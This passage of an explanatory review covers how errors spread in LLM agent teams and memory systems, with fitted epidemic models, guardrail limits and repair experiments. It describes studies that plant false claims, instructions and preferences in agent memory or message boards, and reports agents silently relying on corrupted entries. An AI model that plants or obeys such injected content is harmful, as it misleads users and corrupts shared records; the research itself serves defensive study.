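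Mazhar and colleagues call this silent semantic corruption. In one of their runs, a watermark on an image left the sequence of agents and tools unchanged, but the answer, a list of fractions, came out shorter than it should have been. Sorting the runs by path and answer gives four groups:

| Path compared with clean run | Answer compared with clean run | Share of runs | Median tokens used, relative to clean run |
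|---|---|---|---|
| Changed | Same | 40.3% | 1.5 times |
| Changed | Different | 39.9% | 0.7 times if the run stopped early, 2.1 times if it ran long |
| Same | Different | 15.3% | 1.0 times |
| Same | Same | 4.5% | not given |

Tokens are the units of text that a model reads and writes, so they are a rough measure of cost. The detours that recovered typically used 1.5 times as many tokens as a clean run, and a quarter of them used about 2.5 times as many. Silent errors added no tokens because the agents did not detect them and so did no extra work.

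An alarm that fired whenever the path changed would perform badly on these runs. It would go off in 80.2 percent of them, and in half of those the answer was the same as in the clean run. It would also miss the 15.3 percent with a silent error, more than a quarter of the runs whose answers changed.

Mazhar and colleagues define recovery as giving the same answer as the clean run, whether or not that answer was right. Their cost figures suggest that many clean answers were wrong. Only 16.3 percent of the runs that cost more than twice as much as their clean counterparts gave a correct answer, yet a good share of the recovered detours fall in that range. It is safer to read the 40.3 percent as runs in which the fault did not change the answer than as runs in which the agents got the answer right.

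The rates also depend on the model. Recovered detours made up 48.6 percent of runs with GPT-5-mini, 38.3 percent with Qwen3-235B and 35.4 percent with LLaMA-3.1-70B. Mazhar and colleagues acknowledge that a different way of choosing agents or a longer task could also change the rates.

A run can produce a correct final answer and still leave wrong entries behind. In one of Zhou and colleagues' follow-up tests, every run in the flat arrangement succeeded despite the fault, but in 97.2 percent of them an agent had accepted incorrect evidence. If that evidence stays in a shared workspace, the next job may start from it.

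### Why common guardrails missed the errors

Guardrails in current agent software mostly monitor how a run is going. They detect failed tools and malformed output, limit retries, track confidence scores and cap spending. Mazhar and colleagues argue that these checks depend on a bad entry disturbing the run in some visible way. In the swapped-column example, no tool fails, there are no retries, and the cost is normal.

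The same guardrails may interfere with runs that are recovering. A cap on spending or retries could stop the nine-step revenue job during its cross-checks, while the run with the silent error stays well under the limit. Raising the cap isn't clearly right either, because some expensive runs rarely recover. Runs with watermarked images cost roughly twice as much as clean runs, and only 7.0 percent ended with the clean run's answer. Runs with text-encoding errors cost 2.4 times as much as clean runs, and 23.3 percent ended with the clean run's answer. This argument about guardrails is an inference from the traces, since Mazhar and colleagues did not compare runs with and without particular guardrails.

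They recommend checking data when one agent hands it to another. A rule that headers must line up with their columns, or that growth figures must fall in a plausible range, would have rejected the badly parsed revenue table before anyone used it. But the swapped columns would pass a range check, because growth of −17 and −5 percent is possible. Catching the swap requires comparing the data with the original file. Zhang and colleagues found the same limit in PatchBoard's checks.

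Agents seldom make that comparison unprompted. *AgentPerturb* (2026) examined 30 runs in which the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash succeeded with clean inputs and failed with altered ones. In 27 of them the agent never remarked that a value or conclusion might be wrong, and in two it expressed only passing doubt. In the last run the agent identified a problem but stopped work without rechecking the source or asking the user. Because the sample contains only failures, it excludes any run in which suspicion helped the agent succeed. Still, Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in ordinary failures, where agents rarely acted on the evidence against an error.

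Mazhar and colleagues' system also logs which earlier outputs each result depends on. They use these records to identify which entries a fault could have affected, but leave tracing an error back to its source for later work.

### A plan altered before there was evidence against it

If correcting an entry depends on having something to check it against, it should matter when the entry goes wrong. Zhu, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested this informally in *Don't Lose the Thread*, using a single agent that keeps its own notes. The agent can record its plan and any facts it has verified. It can also clear its conversation history and continue with only the original question and the notes.

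Zhu and colleagues took GAIA runs that had been going well and altered the notes by hand at different points:

- They changed the plan just after the agent had written it. The agent followed the altered plan to the end without objection.
- They changed a verified fact several steps after the agent had recorded it. The agent often noticed, because the search results behind the fact were still in its context window.
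- They changed a fact and the agent had since cleared its history. The agent never recovered.

Their explanation is that the conversation history gives the agent a second source to check against. Just after planning, the agent has no evidence yet, so a plausible altered plan looks the same as the real one. Later, the agent can compare a note with the pages it came from. Clearing the history removes those pages and leaves only the note.

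The explanation is reasonable, but the evidence for it is weak. Zhu and colleagues describe their observations but give no counts, so "often" could mean most of the time or less. The early change was also to a plan and the later ones were to facts, so timing and type of entry varied together. Altered plans may be harder to catch at any stage, because a plan is a set of instructions and a search result rarely contradicts it outright. Altering a fact early and a plan late would separate the effects of timing and type.

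In the formula for the wrong database name, *c* was the chance at each step that somebody notices and repairs the error. The last result suggests that, for this agent, *c* depends on what else is in the context window. It is close to zero before any evidence arrives, rises while the evidence is visible, and drops again when the agent clears its history. A lone agent could still repair the note by repeating the original search, but it would first need a reason to doubt the note.

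Keeping the history does not guarantee that an agent will correct its error either. Zhu and colleagues also describe an agent without the note-keeping tools that worked on a question from BrowseComp, a test that requires long chains of web searches. The question asked for an artist's school, and answering it required identifying a company, its city and two bands. On its fifth turn the agent decided that the company was Coca-Cola, in Atlanta, when the right answer was Bumble Bee Seafoods, in San Diego. It then spent more than thirty turns searching for a nonexistent song about eating insects that mentioned Coca-Cola, and gave up on turn 47 with everything it had read still in its context window. The same model with the note-keeping tools recorded each link as it confirmed it and found the school in 36 turns, though this is one question, chosen to show the tools at their best.

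## How one false claim spreads through a group of agents

The earlier formula for the wrong database name left out copies of the error. In a team, the copies can do more harm than the original, because an agent that accepts a false claim tends to repeat it in its own posts, where other agents read it. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) models this repetition with equations from epidemiology.

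### The spread model

The model follows one false claim through a team. An agent counts as an adopter if its output asserts the claim or relies on it. Four quantities describe the spread:

- *sᵢ*(*t*) is the probability that agent *i* has adopted the claim at round *t*.
- The coverage *S*(*t*) is the average of these probabilities, which is the expected share of the team that holds the claim.
- The transmission probability β is the chance that one adopter's output makes a reader adopt the claim in the next round.
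- The recovery rate δ is the chance per round that an adopter drops the claim, whether by forgetting it, correcting itself or checking an outside source.

The recovery rate resembles *c*, the chance of repair in the earlier formula. The difference is that each agent has to recover separately, whereas a single repair fixed the line for every reader.

Suppose β is 0.37, and an agent that has not adopted the claim reads posts by two agents that have. Each post fails to persuade it with probability 0.63. Both fail with probability 0.63² ≈ 0.40, so the agent adopts the claim with probability 0.60. The general rule also allows for uncertainty about who has adopted the claim so far:

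*sᵢ*(*t* + 1) = (1 − δ) *sᵢ*(*t*) + (1 − *sᵢ*(*t*)) × [1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − β *sⱼ*(*t*))]

The product runs over every agent *j* whose output agent *i* reads. The part before the plus sign covers adopters that keep the claim, and the part after it covers new adopters.

### When a small error grows

While the claim is still rare, 1 − *sᵢ* is close to 1 and products of two small probabilities are negligible. The rule then reduces to a sum:

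*sᵢ*(*t* + 1) ≈ (1 − δ) *sᵢ*(*t*) + β ∑ⱼ *sⱼ*(*t*)

Whether a false claim keeps spreading depends on which agents read which others. The adjacency matrix *A* records this, with a 1 wherever agent *i* reads agent *j* and a 0 everywhere else. Its spectral radius ρ(*A*), the size of its largest eigenvalue, reflects how quickly the number of routes through the network multiplies as the routes get longer. *Spectral Methods in Complex Systems* (2025) explains this connection using sums over infection paths.

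If five agents all read each other's posts, as on a blackboard, each post has four readers, whose own posts each have four readers. A claim can travel from one agent along 4 routes of one step, 16 of two steps and 64 of three. The number of routes quadruples with each step, so ρ(*A*) = 4. In a star, four workers exchange messages only with a hub. The hub can send a claim to four workers, but each worker can send it only to the hub, so the number of routes quadruples every two steps and ρ(*A*) = 2.

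The probabilities therefore multiply by roughly 1 − δ + βρ(*A*) per round, and the claim spreads if this factor exceeds 1, which means

βρ(*A*) > δ.

*Epidemic Threshold of an SIS Model in Dynamic Switching Networks* (2015) has the same factor for diseases that people can catch more than once.

For the five-agent blackboard, Xie and colleagues' fitted values are β = 0.37 and δ = 0.025. The factor is 0.975 + 0.37 × 4 = 2.455, so one adopter becomes about 2.46 expected adopters after one round. After two rounds, the approximation gives 6.0 adopters, which is more than the number of agents in the team. The full rule gives 3.9, because an agent that already holds the claim cannot adopt it again. At this recovery rate, the claim would fade only if β were below 0.025/4, or about 0.006.

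Each agent that joins a blackboard reads every post, so ρ(*A*) rises with the size of the team. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (Niu, Shu and Zhao, 2026) tested the effect of extra links with six copies of grok-4.3. The average number of direct neighbors that adopted a false claim rose from 0.67 with two links per agent to 1.67 with five, while the share of exposed neighbors that adopted it stayed at one third. The experiment confirms that more links mean more exposure. It does not measure the model's own tendency to accept false claims, because the prompts displayed a reliability score for each source and the model followed the scores in every decision.

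### What the fitted values measure

Xie and colleagues estimated β and δ from 20 trials per layout, each with five agents and five rounds. The links in each layout determine the spectral radii in the table.

| Layout | β | δ | ρ(*A*) | Final coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 0.67 | 0 | 2 | 100% |
| Layered (a one-way chain) | 0.92 | 0.005 | 0 | 92% |
| Layered, with some return links | 0.85 | 0.020 | depends on which links return | 82% |
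| Mesh (everyone reads everyone) | 0.37 | 0.025 | 4 | 98% |

The fitted curves stay close to the observed averages, but this was an easy test. The "claim" was a random codeword, and any output that contained it counted as adoption. This measures copying, but an agent that copies a codeword might still refuse to rely on a false fact. The fit also used two parameters to match only four averages. It started every agent at the same value, so it did not test whether the model describes spread from a single agent.

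Xie and colleagues tested a more realistic tracer, an outdated notice that a data source had moved, in six agent frameworks. It reached every agent in five of them, including MetaGPT, which has a message pool, and an average of 89 percent of agents in the sixth, LangChain. Reviewers on the teams did not reliably stop it. However, the notice was in one agent's system-level instructions, which models usually treat as authoritative, so an ordinary mistake may spread less easily.

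How far a false claim spreads also depends on which agent it starts with. In CrewAI and LangGraph, two star-shaped frameworks, a claim that started with the central agent had an infection rate of 100 percent. When it started with a worker, the rate was 15.9 percent in CrewAI and 9.7 percent in LangGraph. The growth condition doesn't capture this difference because ρ(*A*) is the same wherever the claim starts.

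### A one-way chain

The growth condition has its clearest trouble with the chain, where agent 1 writes for agent 2, agent 2 for agent 3, and so on to agent 5. Nothing ever comes back, so no route is longer than four steps and ρ(*A*) is zero. Li, Wang and Van Mieghem (2013), in *Epidemic threshold in directed networks*, describe a milder version of this effect: the spectral radius falls as more of a network's links run one way. Since βρ(*A*) = 0 is less than δ = 0.005, the condition predicts that the claim will not take off. It reached 92 percent coverage.

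The condition describes what happens eventually, so there is no mathematical contradiction. In the model, the claim eventually fades from a chain because the first agent cannot catch it again after dropping it. But at a recovery rate of 0.005, that agent would need about 138 rounds to have an even chance of dropping the claim, and the experiment lasted five. In a single pass down the chain, the claim reaches an expected 1 + 0.92 + 0.92² + 0.92³ + 0.92⁴ ≈ 4.3 of the five agents.

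Xie and colleagues do not discuss this case. They fit the full update rule, which handles chains, and in their limitations section they describe the condition as a heuristic and not a calibrated predictor of risk. Niu and colleagues derive a similar threshold and include the missing qualification that every agent must be able to reach every other by some route. They also note that a claim's reach and its temporary growth can depend on the layout even when the threshold does not.

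Other experiments on chains have had mixed results. In *OrchestraBench*, Chen, Gu and colleagues (2026) planted one error early in arithmetic pipelines run by Claude Sonnet 4.6. The error corrupted an average of 0.93 later stages in a three-stage pipeline and 4.67 in a seven-stage one. Three kinds of fault corrupted every later stage. Chen and colleagues call this partly structural, because a correct calculation on a wrong number still gives a wrong result. Failed tool calls corrupted no later stages, because the agent did the calculation itself.

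In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) had three agents answer general-knowledge questions in turn, and a score for false or unsupported content fell instead, from 0.422 at the first agent to 0.272 at the last. Each agent saw the original question and could draw on its own knowledge, so it did not have to rely only on the previous answer. However, factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769.

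### Several copies of one entry

The update rule treats each post as a separate chance, with probability β, to persuade the reader. With β = 0.37, an agent that reads the claim from four adopters adopts it with probability 1 − 0.63⁴, or about 84 percent. But if all four copied it from the same blackboard entry, an agent with a reason to doubt one copy has the same reason to doubt the others. In the extreme case, the four posts have the same effect as one, and the probability stays at 37 percent.

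The fitted values may reflect this kind of overlap. If β measured only how readily an agent accepts a claim, it should be about the same in every layout, but it is 0.92 in the chain, where an agent reads one other, and 0.37 in the mesh, where it reads four. A mesh agent reading four adopters has an 84 percent chance of adopting the claim, close to the 92 percent for a chain agent reading one, which would fit with extra copies adding little. This is speculative, since agents in a mesh also have more text to read and may overlook the codeword. Copies can still matter. In *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (2026), adversarial agents planted a claim on shared message boards, and removing repeated copies cut false answers from 58 to 2 percent.

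Agents may also react alike to a false entry, which makes it more likely that they all adopt it and none is left to object. Suppose four agents read the entry for the first time, each with a 37 percent chance of adopting it. All four adopt it in only 2 percent of runs if they react independently, but in 37 percent if they are copies of one model and react identically. The expected number of adopters is 1.48 in both cases.

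Beaumaster and Schrater (2026), in *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, measured how often copies of a model make the same mistake. Models read the opening rounds of Hanabi, a cooperative card game, and inferred which hinting convention each player followed. Claude Opus 5.5 misread 11 percent of the players it had evidence about. Three independent readers with that error rate would all misread the same player 0.15 percent of the time, but three copies of Opus 5.5 did so 9 percent of the time. Using different Claude models lowered this only to 7.5 percent. The models were interpreting evidence, not deciding whether to believe another agent, but agents that share both a blackboard and a model probably behave more like the three copies than like independent readers.

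Comparing answers helps agents less when they share mistakes, which weakens one argument for letting them read each other widely. Niu and colleagues calculate that in a team of 32 agents, each right 65 percent of the time, an agent needs 16 neighbors for a majority vote to be right 90 percent of the time, assuming the answers are independent. Agents that share mistakes would need more neighbors, or might never reach 90 percent.

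### Checking claims between agents

Xie and colleagues' remedy leaves the links alone and tries to lower β. A program between the agents keeps a lineage graph, which records each claim, its source and the claims that support or contradict it. (Lineage in stored memory serves a similar purpose across sessions.) Each message goes through four steps:

1. A language model splits the message into atomic claims, each small enough to check by itself.
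2. A small classifier compares each claim with the claims already confirmed.
3. Supported claims pass. If a claim contradicts a confirmed one, the program returns the message to its author with the evidence and asks for a rewrite.
4. Claims that are neither supported nor contradicted stay out of the trusted record unless a check confirms them. Speed mode forwards them with a warning tag. Balanced mode checks those from influential agents, such as summarizers, and Strict mode checks them all.

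The table gives averages over three frameworks and includes self-review by each agent for comparison. Token and time figures are per usable output without the false claim.

| Method | Final outputs without the false claim | Usable outputs without it | Tokens | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-review | 32% | 32% | 12,749 | 92 |
| Speed | 89% | 88% | 21,227 | 150 |
| Balanced | 93% | 91% | 30,844 | 180 |
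| Strict | 94% | 93% | 57,610 | 218 |

Strict mode uses 2.7 times as many tokens as Speed mode for a success rate five percentage points higher. Some individual results were also weaker than the averages. In one condition on LangGraph, Speed mode kept out the false claim in only 58 percent of runs. Blocking is essential to Strict mode. When Xie and colleagues removed it but kept the checks, only 3 percent of outputs were free of the claim, and runs used about 35,000 tokens each.

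Honest mistakes could be harder for this program to catch than the false claims in the test. The experimenters planted those claims and also built the knowledge base that the program checked them against, so it probably contained the relevant facts. For a mistake about one customer's database, the program may have nothing to check against. If it confirms a false claim, it will start to reject true messages that contradict that claim. Whether the warning tags work also depends on the model reading them, since hedged wording did not stop every model in Kwon's tests.

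The growth condition errs in the opposite direction for these protected runs than it did for the chain. In a mesh built with AutoGen, Speed reduced the fitted β from 0.26 to 0.05 and final coverage from 76 to 17 percent. Yet βρ(*A*) still exceeded δ by 0.15, so the condition predicts growth. At a factor of 1.15 per round, coverage doubles about every five rounds. A short job may finish before that growth matters, but it might matter for agents that share a blackboard for weeks. Speed did not raise the fitted recovery rate, which suggests that it keeps claims from spreading but does little to help agents that have already adopted them.

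### Predicting spread from each agent's responses

A single β gives a careful reviewer the same adoption rate as a summarizer that repeats everything. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) uses a separate rate for each pair of agents, but its stability test still relies on a spectral radius, so it has the same difficulty with chains. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents a model without a threshold, REPA (Response-Aware Error Propagation among Agents), which uses measurements of each agent to predict how strongly an error changes the final output.

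Yu and colleagues run each question with and without an inserted error. A language model then scores how much each agent's input and output differ between the two runs, on four kinds of error such as factual mistakes and unfaithfulness to sources. REPA uses these scores to estimate how upstream changes combine in an agent's input and how much of the change in its input carries over to its output.

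REPA predicts the final change by multiplying the responses along each route and adding the results. As a simplified example, suppose a researcher passes on 0.9 of a change, a reviewer 0.3 and a writer 0.8. If the writer sees only the reviewer's text, the final change is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.8 ≈ 0.22. If the writer also reads the researcher's notes in full, that route adds 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, for a total of about 0.94, and the reviewer's caution does little to limit the change.

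With several kinds of error, the responses become matrices. If *W* holds the effect of each agent's output on the next agent's output, the sum over routes is

*I* + *W* + *W*² + … + *W*ᴸ,

where *I* stands for routes with no further steps and *L* is the length of the longest route. REPA counts every model call as a separate point, so even a discussion with feedback becomes a finite set of forward routes, and a one-way chain needs no special treatment. It does not assume that routes act independently, although it does assume that their effects add up.

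The main test used HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents, with six workflows and three Qwen models. The rank correlation between REPA's predicted sensitivity and the measured sensitivity averaged 0.84, where 1 means a perfect ordering. Direct regression, which predicts the final change from the inserted error and ignores the agents in between, averaged 0.47. REPA was only slightly better at predicting the size of the change, with an average error of 0.22 to 0.24 against 0.25 to 0.26 for direct regression, so it is more useful for ranking setups by fragility than for estimating the damage.

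Some of REPA's advantage may come from taking into account where the error entered. The direct regression used one formula for errors given to a single agent and errors in input shared by every agent, even though shared errors did much more damage. Averaged over the workflows, an error in shared input lowered accuracy by 16 to 27 percentage points, while an error given to one agent lowered it by about 2 to 4. The scoring model also received details of the inserted error, which may have affected its scores despite an instruction to ignore them.

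Yu and colleagues also used a related method to find an agent they had disabled. The method discounts changes inherited from upstream agents, and it identified the disabled agent in 77 percent of cases, compared with 43 percent for picking the agent with the largest change. However, the disabled agent produced only a placeholder, which is much easier to spot than a plausible false entry. The method also needs a healthy run of the same question for comparison, which a working system would rarely have.

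## A false memory followed for twelve turns of conversation

In the model of spread between agents, an agent that accepts a false claim has a fixed chance of dropping it each round. A single assistant with a long-term memory can also drop an error over time. In *When Errors Become Memories*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how long that takes by planting one wrong statement in a conversation between a user and an assistant and following it for twelve more turns.

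### Four versions of each conversation

Xiao and colleagues built 144 conversations of 15 turns, each with an error in the assistant's answer at turn 3. The errors were spread evenly over six kinds of information: constraints, decisions, plans, preferences, profile details and routines.

A wrong answer can affect later answers in two ways. Suppose a user's flight leaves on 21 May and the assistant writes "12 May". The memory software may store the wrong date, which the assistant may later read. The user may also believe the answer and ask, "What should I finish before the 12th?" That question puts the wrong date back into the conversation even if the memory is correct.

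To separate the routes, the experimenters prepared a correct and an incorrect answer for turn 3 that differed only in the one fact. They then ran every combination:

| Version | Answer passed to the memory software | Answer passed to the simulated user |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Correct | Correct |
| Memory only | Wrong | Correct |
| Question only | Correct | Wrong |
| Both | Wrong | Wrong |

Each version then continued independently. The model Qwen2.5-32B played the user, and one of two smaller models, Qwen2.5-7B or OLMo3-7B, played the assistant.

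The total effect of the error is the difference between the "both" and "clean" versions. The effect of one route is the difference between the version with that route alone and the clean version. The remainder is the interaction:

interaction = total effect − memory effect − question effect.

Suppose the error appears in 0 percent of conversations in the clean version, 50 percent with the memory route alone, 20 percent with the question route alone and 55 percent with both. The interaction is then −15 percentage points (55 − 50 − 20), because some conversations would have gone wrong by either route. In the experiment, the interaction was mostly negative or close to zero.

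### Four ways to look for the error

The study looked for the error in four places at every turn:

- **In memory:** whether the stored text contains the error just before the assistant answers.
- **In natural answers:** whether the assistant's ordinary reply states the error or relies on it.
- **Under direct questioning:** whether the error appears when the experimenters ask about that fact, using the same question in all four versions.
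- **In answer probabilities:** how strongly the model leans toward the wrong answer, whatever it actually writes.

Quoting the error in order to correct it does not count. The last measure compares the probabilities the model assigns to a prepared wrong answer and a prepared right one:

preference for the error = log₂ P(wrong answer) / tokens in wrong answer − log₂ P(right answer) / tokens in right answer.

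Dividing by the number of tokens keeps a longer answer from looking improbable just because of its length. A value of 1 means that the wrong answer's tokens are on average twice as probable as the right answer's.

### How fast the error faded

One turn after the error, Qwen2.5-7B repeated or relied on it in about 58 percentage points more conversations than in the clean version, and OLMo3-7B in about 64 points more (total effects on natural answers of 0.584 and 0.642). By the twelfth turn, the effects had fallen to 0.040 and 0.067. If the decline was steady, the effect halved about every three turns.

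Traces in memory and under direct questioning lasted longer. On the first turn, the error's effect under direct questioning was 0.944 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.767 for OLMo3-7B. The answer probabilities shifted toward the wrong answer by 2.726 and 1.646 bits, respectively, so the ratio of the wrong answer's token probability to the right answer's was about 6.6 and 3.1 times as high as in the clean version.

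Natural answers probably recover sooner partly because conversations change subject. If the user starts asking about restaurants, the assistant has no reason to mention the flight, but the wrong date may still be in memory. A developer who reads only the transcript could conclude that the error is gone, even though a question about the flight would bring it back.

The in-memory effect started at 1.0 for both models because Xiao and colleagues kept only the conversations in which the wrong answer put the error into memory and the correct answer did not. That left 125 of the 144 conversations for Qwen2.5-7B and 120 for OLMo3-7B. All the results therefore describe errors that an assistant has already stored. The average effect of a wrong answer across all 144 conversations would be somewhat smaller.

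The memory route contributed more than the question route to the error on three measures, which were the contents of memory, the answers to direct questions and the answer probabilities. The question route starts at zero for memory and answer probabilities, because the question-only version begins with a clean memory and the probabilities depend only on the memory and the test question. Direct questioning is a fairer comparison because the assistant can also pick up the error from the conversation.

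How long an error lasted also depended on the kind of information. With Qwen2.5-7B, wrong preferences lasted longest, mainly because of memory, while wrong plans and routines persisted more because of the user's later questions. With OLMo3-7B, wrong plans lasted longest. Each category had at most 24 conversations, so these rankings are tentative.

The model that played the user also judged whether each text contained the error. Xiao and colleagues had another model, GLM-5.2, repeat all 35,280 judgements, and 91.9 percent matched. GLM-5.2 found fewer errors overall, but the curves kept almost the same shape, so the pattern of decay is more reliable than the exact levels. The simulated user is harder to check. A real traveler may know the flight date and correct the assistant immediately, in which case the error would not last as long.

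### Why separate entries keep errors longer

The main experiment used a memory modeled on MemoryBank, an earlier design in which a model rewrites the whole memory after every turn, combining old and new information. Xiao and colleagues also tested a store that saves each turn as a separate entry. Before each answer, the assistant receives the three entries whose wording overlaps most with the question.

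The error gradually disappeared from the rewritten memory but stayed in the store of separate entries. A statement in a rewritten memory lasts only if every rewrite keeps it. If each rewrite has a 90 percent chance of keeping it, the chance that it remains after twelve rewrites is 0.9¹² ≈ 28 percent. Separate entries aren't rewritten, so an error in one remains until someone corrects or deletes it.

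The comparison measures only whether the error was in memory. An entry affects an answer only if the search selects it, so separate entries do not necessarily cause more wrong answers.

Rewriting is also a poor way to remove errors, because it loses correct information too. In one set of tests, *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) reports 43.2 percent accuracy when a model kept rewriting its lessons in place and 50.0 percent when it only added new ones. Agents that kept the raw records of their earlier work reached 76.6 percent.

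In *MemDoctor*, Jiang, Liao and colleagues (2026) studied a design between these two. Their system writes one record per turn and merges it with an older record only when both describe the same thing. They edited records from long conversations that included images, then let the system process the rest of each conversation as usual. In one edit, an omission, they replaced "20–40%" with "a significant amount" in a record of how much warehouses near airports can cut delivery lead time.

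A later merge can restore the correct fact, but 65 percent of omissions and 80 percent of distortions remained uncorrected in memory at the end of the conversation. In a distortion, the edit replaced the right value with a plausible wrong one.

### When no other evidence survives

Jiang and colleagues paired each error with a control run, in which they usually just reordered the sentences of the same records, to allow for ordinary variation between runs. Distortions led to wrong answers in 45 percent of cases, compared with 2 percent in the control runs. Omissions led to wrong answers in 28 percent of cases, compared with 3 percent in the control runs. After a distortion, 97 percent of the wrong answers cited the faulty record as evidence.

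The damage was much greater when no other record or image could supply the fact:

| Error | Other evidence available | Cases | Wrong answers with the error | Wrong answers in the control run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | No | 75 | 71% | 3% |
| Distortion | Yes | 58 | 12% | 2% |
| Omission | No | 49 | 61% | 2% |
| Omission | Yes | 81 | 9% | 4% |

Part of this contrast comes from how Jiang and colleagues sorted the cases. They counted other evidence as available if the system could still answer the question correctly just after the edit, so the "yes" rows contain only cases where the system had already answered correctly once despite the error. The table does show that this protection usually lasted through the later merges. It might not last if the same mistake entered several records, but the study did not test this because it planted one error at a time.

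Missing evidence also makes an error hard to correct after someone points it out. In *Reclaim Evaluation*, Kwon (2026) gave models short arithmetic problems, such as the total price of 7 notebooks at $4 and 9 pens at $2. The right total is $46, but the model answered $55 because of a false statement that the pens together cost $27. A new session then began with only a short note from the first, and the user told the model that the pens subtotal was wrong.

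When the note contained the original prices, Llama-3.1-8B and the much stronger grok-4.3 recovered the right total in at least 99 percent of cases. When it contained only the wrong total, neither model ever did, since the bill can't be recalculated without the prices. Both models always declined to answer when the note was empty, but with the wrong total in the note, Llama gave a wrong number in 17 percent of cases and grok in 57 percent.

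Four models from OpenAI and Anthropic avoided this by declining to answer in both conditions. But when Kwon required them to fill in a number, they returned the old wrong total in 72 to 100 percent of cases. Many software tools also have required fields, so a model that declines to answer in conversation may still pass a stale value to a tool.

### Planted preferences, instructions and facts

A model can also use what it learned in training as evidence against a false entry. *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* (Wang, 2026) compared false facts with content that training gives a model no reason to doubt. This security study planted its material deliberately, but a model would have no more reason to doubt an honest mistake with the same wording.

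Wang planted a false fact (such as "the capital of France is Lyon"), a preference ("always recommend Python"), an instruction or a sign-off style. After the conversation moved to other subjects, Wang asked test questions to check whether the planted content still affected the answers. Llama-3.1-8B had ten trials of each kind over ten turns. GPT-4o-mini and two sizes of Qwen2.5-coder had five trials of each kind over twenty turns. The table gives the number of affected trials at the start and at the end.

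| Planted content | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-coder (each size) | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | 10 → 10 | 5 → 5 | 5 → 5 |
| Instruction | 10 → 10 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 5 |
| Sign-off style | 9 → 1 | 5 → 0 | 3 → 5 |
| False fact | 0 → 0 | 0 → 5 | 0 → 0 |

Only the preference persisted on every model. Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4o-mini rejected the false fact, probably because it contradicted something they had learned well in training, but both Qwen2.5-coder models eventually accepted it. A test at the start would have missed the Qwen models' change and GPT-4o-mini's later adoption of the instruction.

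These samples are small, so even ten affected trials out of ten are compatible with a true rate as low as 72 percent. The planted text also probably stayed in the context window throughout, so the experiment measures how long a model keeps following an entry it can still read, not how long a memory system retains it.

The preference result is probably more relevant to agents. A model may know that Paris is the capital of France, but it cannot learn from training whether a company keeps its customer records in `crm_old` or `crm_live`. Most entries in a project's plan or memory are project-specific facts like this, so a model's general knowledge offers little protection against errors in them.

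### Repairing the memory or the conversation

Xiao and colleagues also tested which part of the system to repair. Just before the third turn after the error, they restored the conversation history, the memory or both, then asked direct questions over the following turns. The test used Qwen2.5-7B with the rewritten memory.

| Repair | Average remaining effect | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.178 | – |
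| Conversation only (question repair) | 0.129 | 27.5% |
| Memory only | 0.053 | 70.2% |
| Both | 0.003 | 98.3% |

Repairing the memory worked much better than repairing the conversation, but the error still had some effect until both were repaired. Repairing both removed nearly all of the effect, as expected, because it made the run almost identical to one that never had the error. Even without any repair, the effect fell from 0.944 on the first turn to an average of 0.178 over the test period.

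The experimenters knew what the error was and had a clean version of the conversation for comparison. A deployed assistant has neither, although restoring a version of the memory saved before the error would come close to the experiment's memory repair. The experimenters did not test repairs on memory stored as separate entries, where the error lasts longer and repairing the memory might matter even more.

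Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, found the same ordering in two working agent systems, Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw. In their tests, a user makes a doubtful claim in one session, and the agent may save it and rely on it in the next. They used the model MiniMax-M3 to compare two corrections made between the sessions. The user either took the claim back in conversation or asked the agent to correct or delete its saved note.

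| System | No correction | Claim taken back | Request to edit the note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes-Agent | 36.3% | 33.6% | 30.3% |
| OpenClaw | 37.9% | 35.1% | 31.6% |

The percentages combine four signs that later answers relied on the claim. The improvements look small because the agents had saved the claim in fewer than a quarter of runs, and even without a saved claim, the failure rate was 30.0 percent with Hermes-Agent and 32.6 percent with OpenClaw. Requests to edit the note therefore removed most of the extra failures that saving could have caused.

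The reason the requests worked is less clear, because about three quarters of the saved claims were still in the notes afterward. The agents may have added a correction beside the old claim, which would help as long as a later session read both. If a search returned only the old claim, the error could come back.

The twelve-turn experiment used 7-billion-parameter models, but Mao and colleagues also tested sixteen models, including GPT-6-Sol. The newest models in four families failed 40.8 percent of the time when the agent had saved the claim and 16.8 percent when it had not. Their predecessors failed 75.9 and 47.3 percent of the time. Saving does not explain all of the gap between runs with and without a saved claim, since an agent may be more likely both to save and to repeat a claim it finds convincing. Even when they compared runs of the same task across all the models, runs with a saved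 claim failed 28.4 percentage points more often.

Both repair experiments depend on someone knowing that the entry is wrong. Jiang and colleagues tested a program that works without being told this. After every answer, the model that built the memory checks whether the facts needed for that answer are in the records, in earlier versions of them or in the stored images. If the program traces the problem to the way a record was written, it rewrites that record from the original conversation.

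On 1,711 questions, this corrected 94 of 467 wrong answers but made 44 of 1,244 right answers wrong, raising accuracy from 72.7 to 75.6 percent. Planted distortions were especially hard to find. Before being told that its answer was wrong, the model missed about two thirds of them because the faulty record supported the answer.

The model made the same mistake with the warehouse record. It accepted "a significant amount" as the answer because the record contained those words. A separate check found that the record did not state how much time the warehouse saved, so the program recovered "20–40%" from the original conversation.

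## Agents that reuse their own wrong records and lessons

Agents also store records of their own work so they can start a new task from a similar one they have already done. An error in a record can affect how the agent does the whole new task, not just one fact in its answer. The agent often stores the new run too, so each time it repeats the error, it can add another copy to memory.

### Past runs as examples

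Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) found in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* that the more a new task resembled a stored one, the more the agent's output resembled the stored output. This tendency, which they call experience-following, helps when the stored run was right, but it also leads the agent to repeat the error when the run was wrong.

They tested three agents:

- A clinical agent writes code to answer questions about hospital records. It retrieves the four stored runs whose questions are closest in meaning to the new one.
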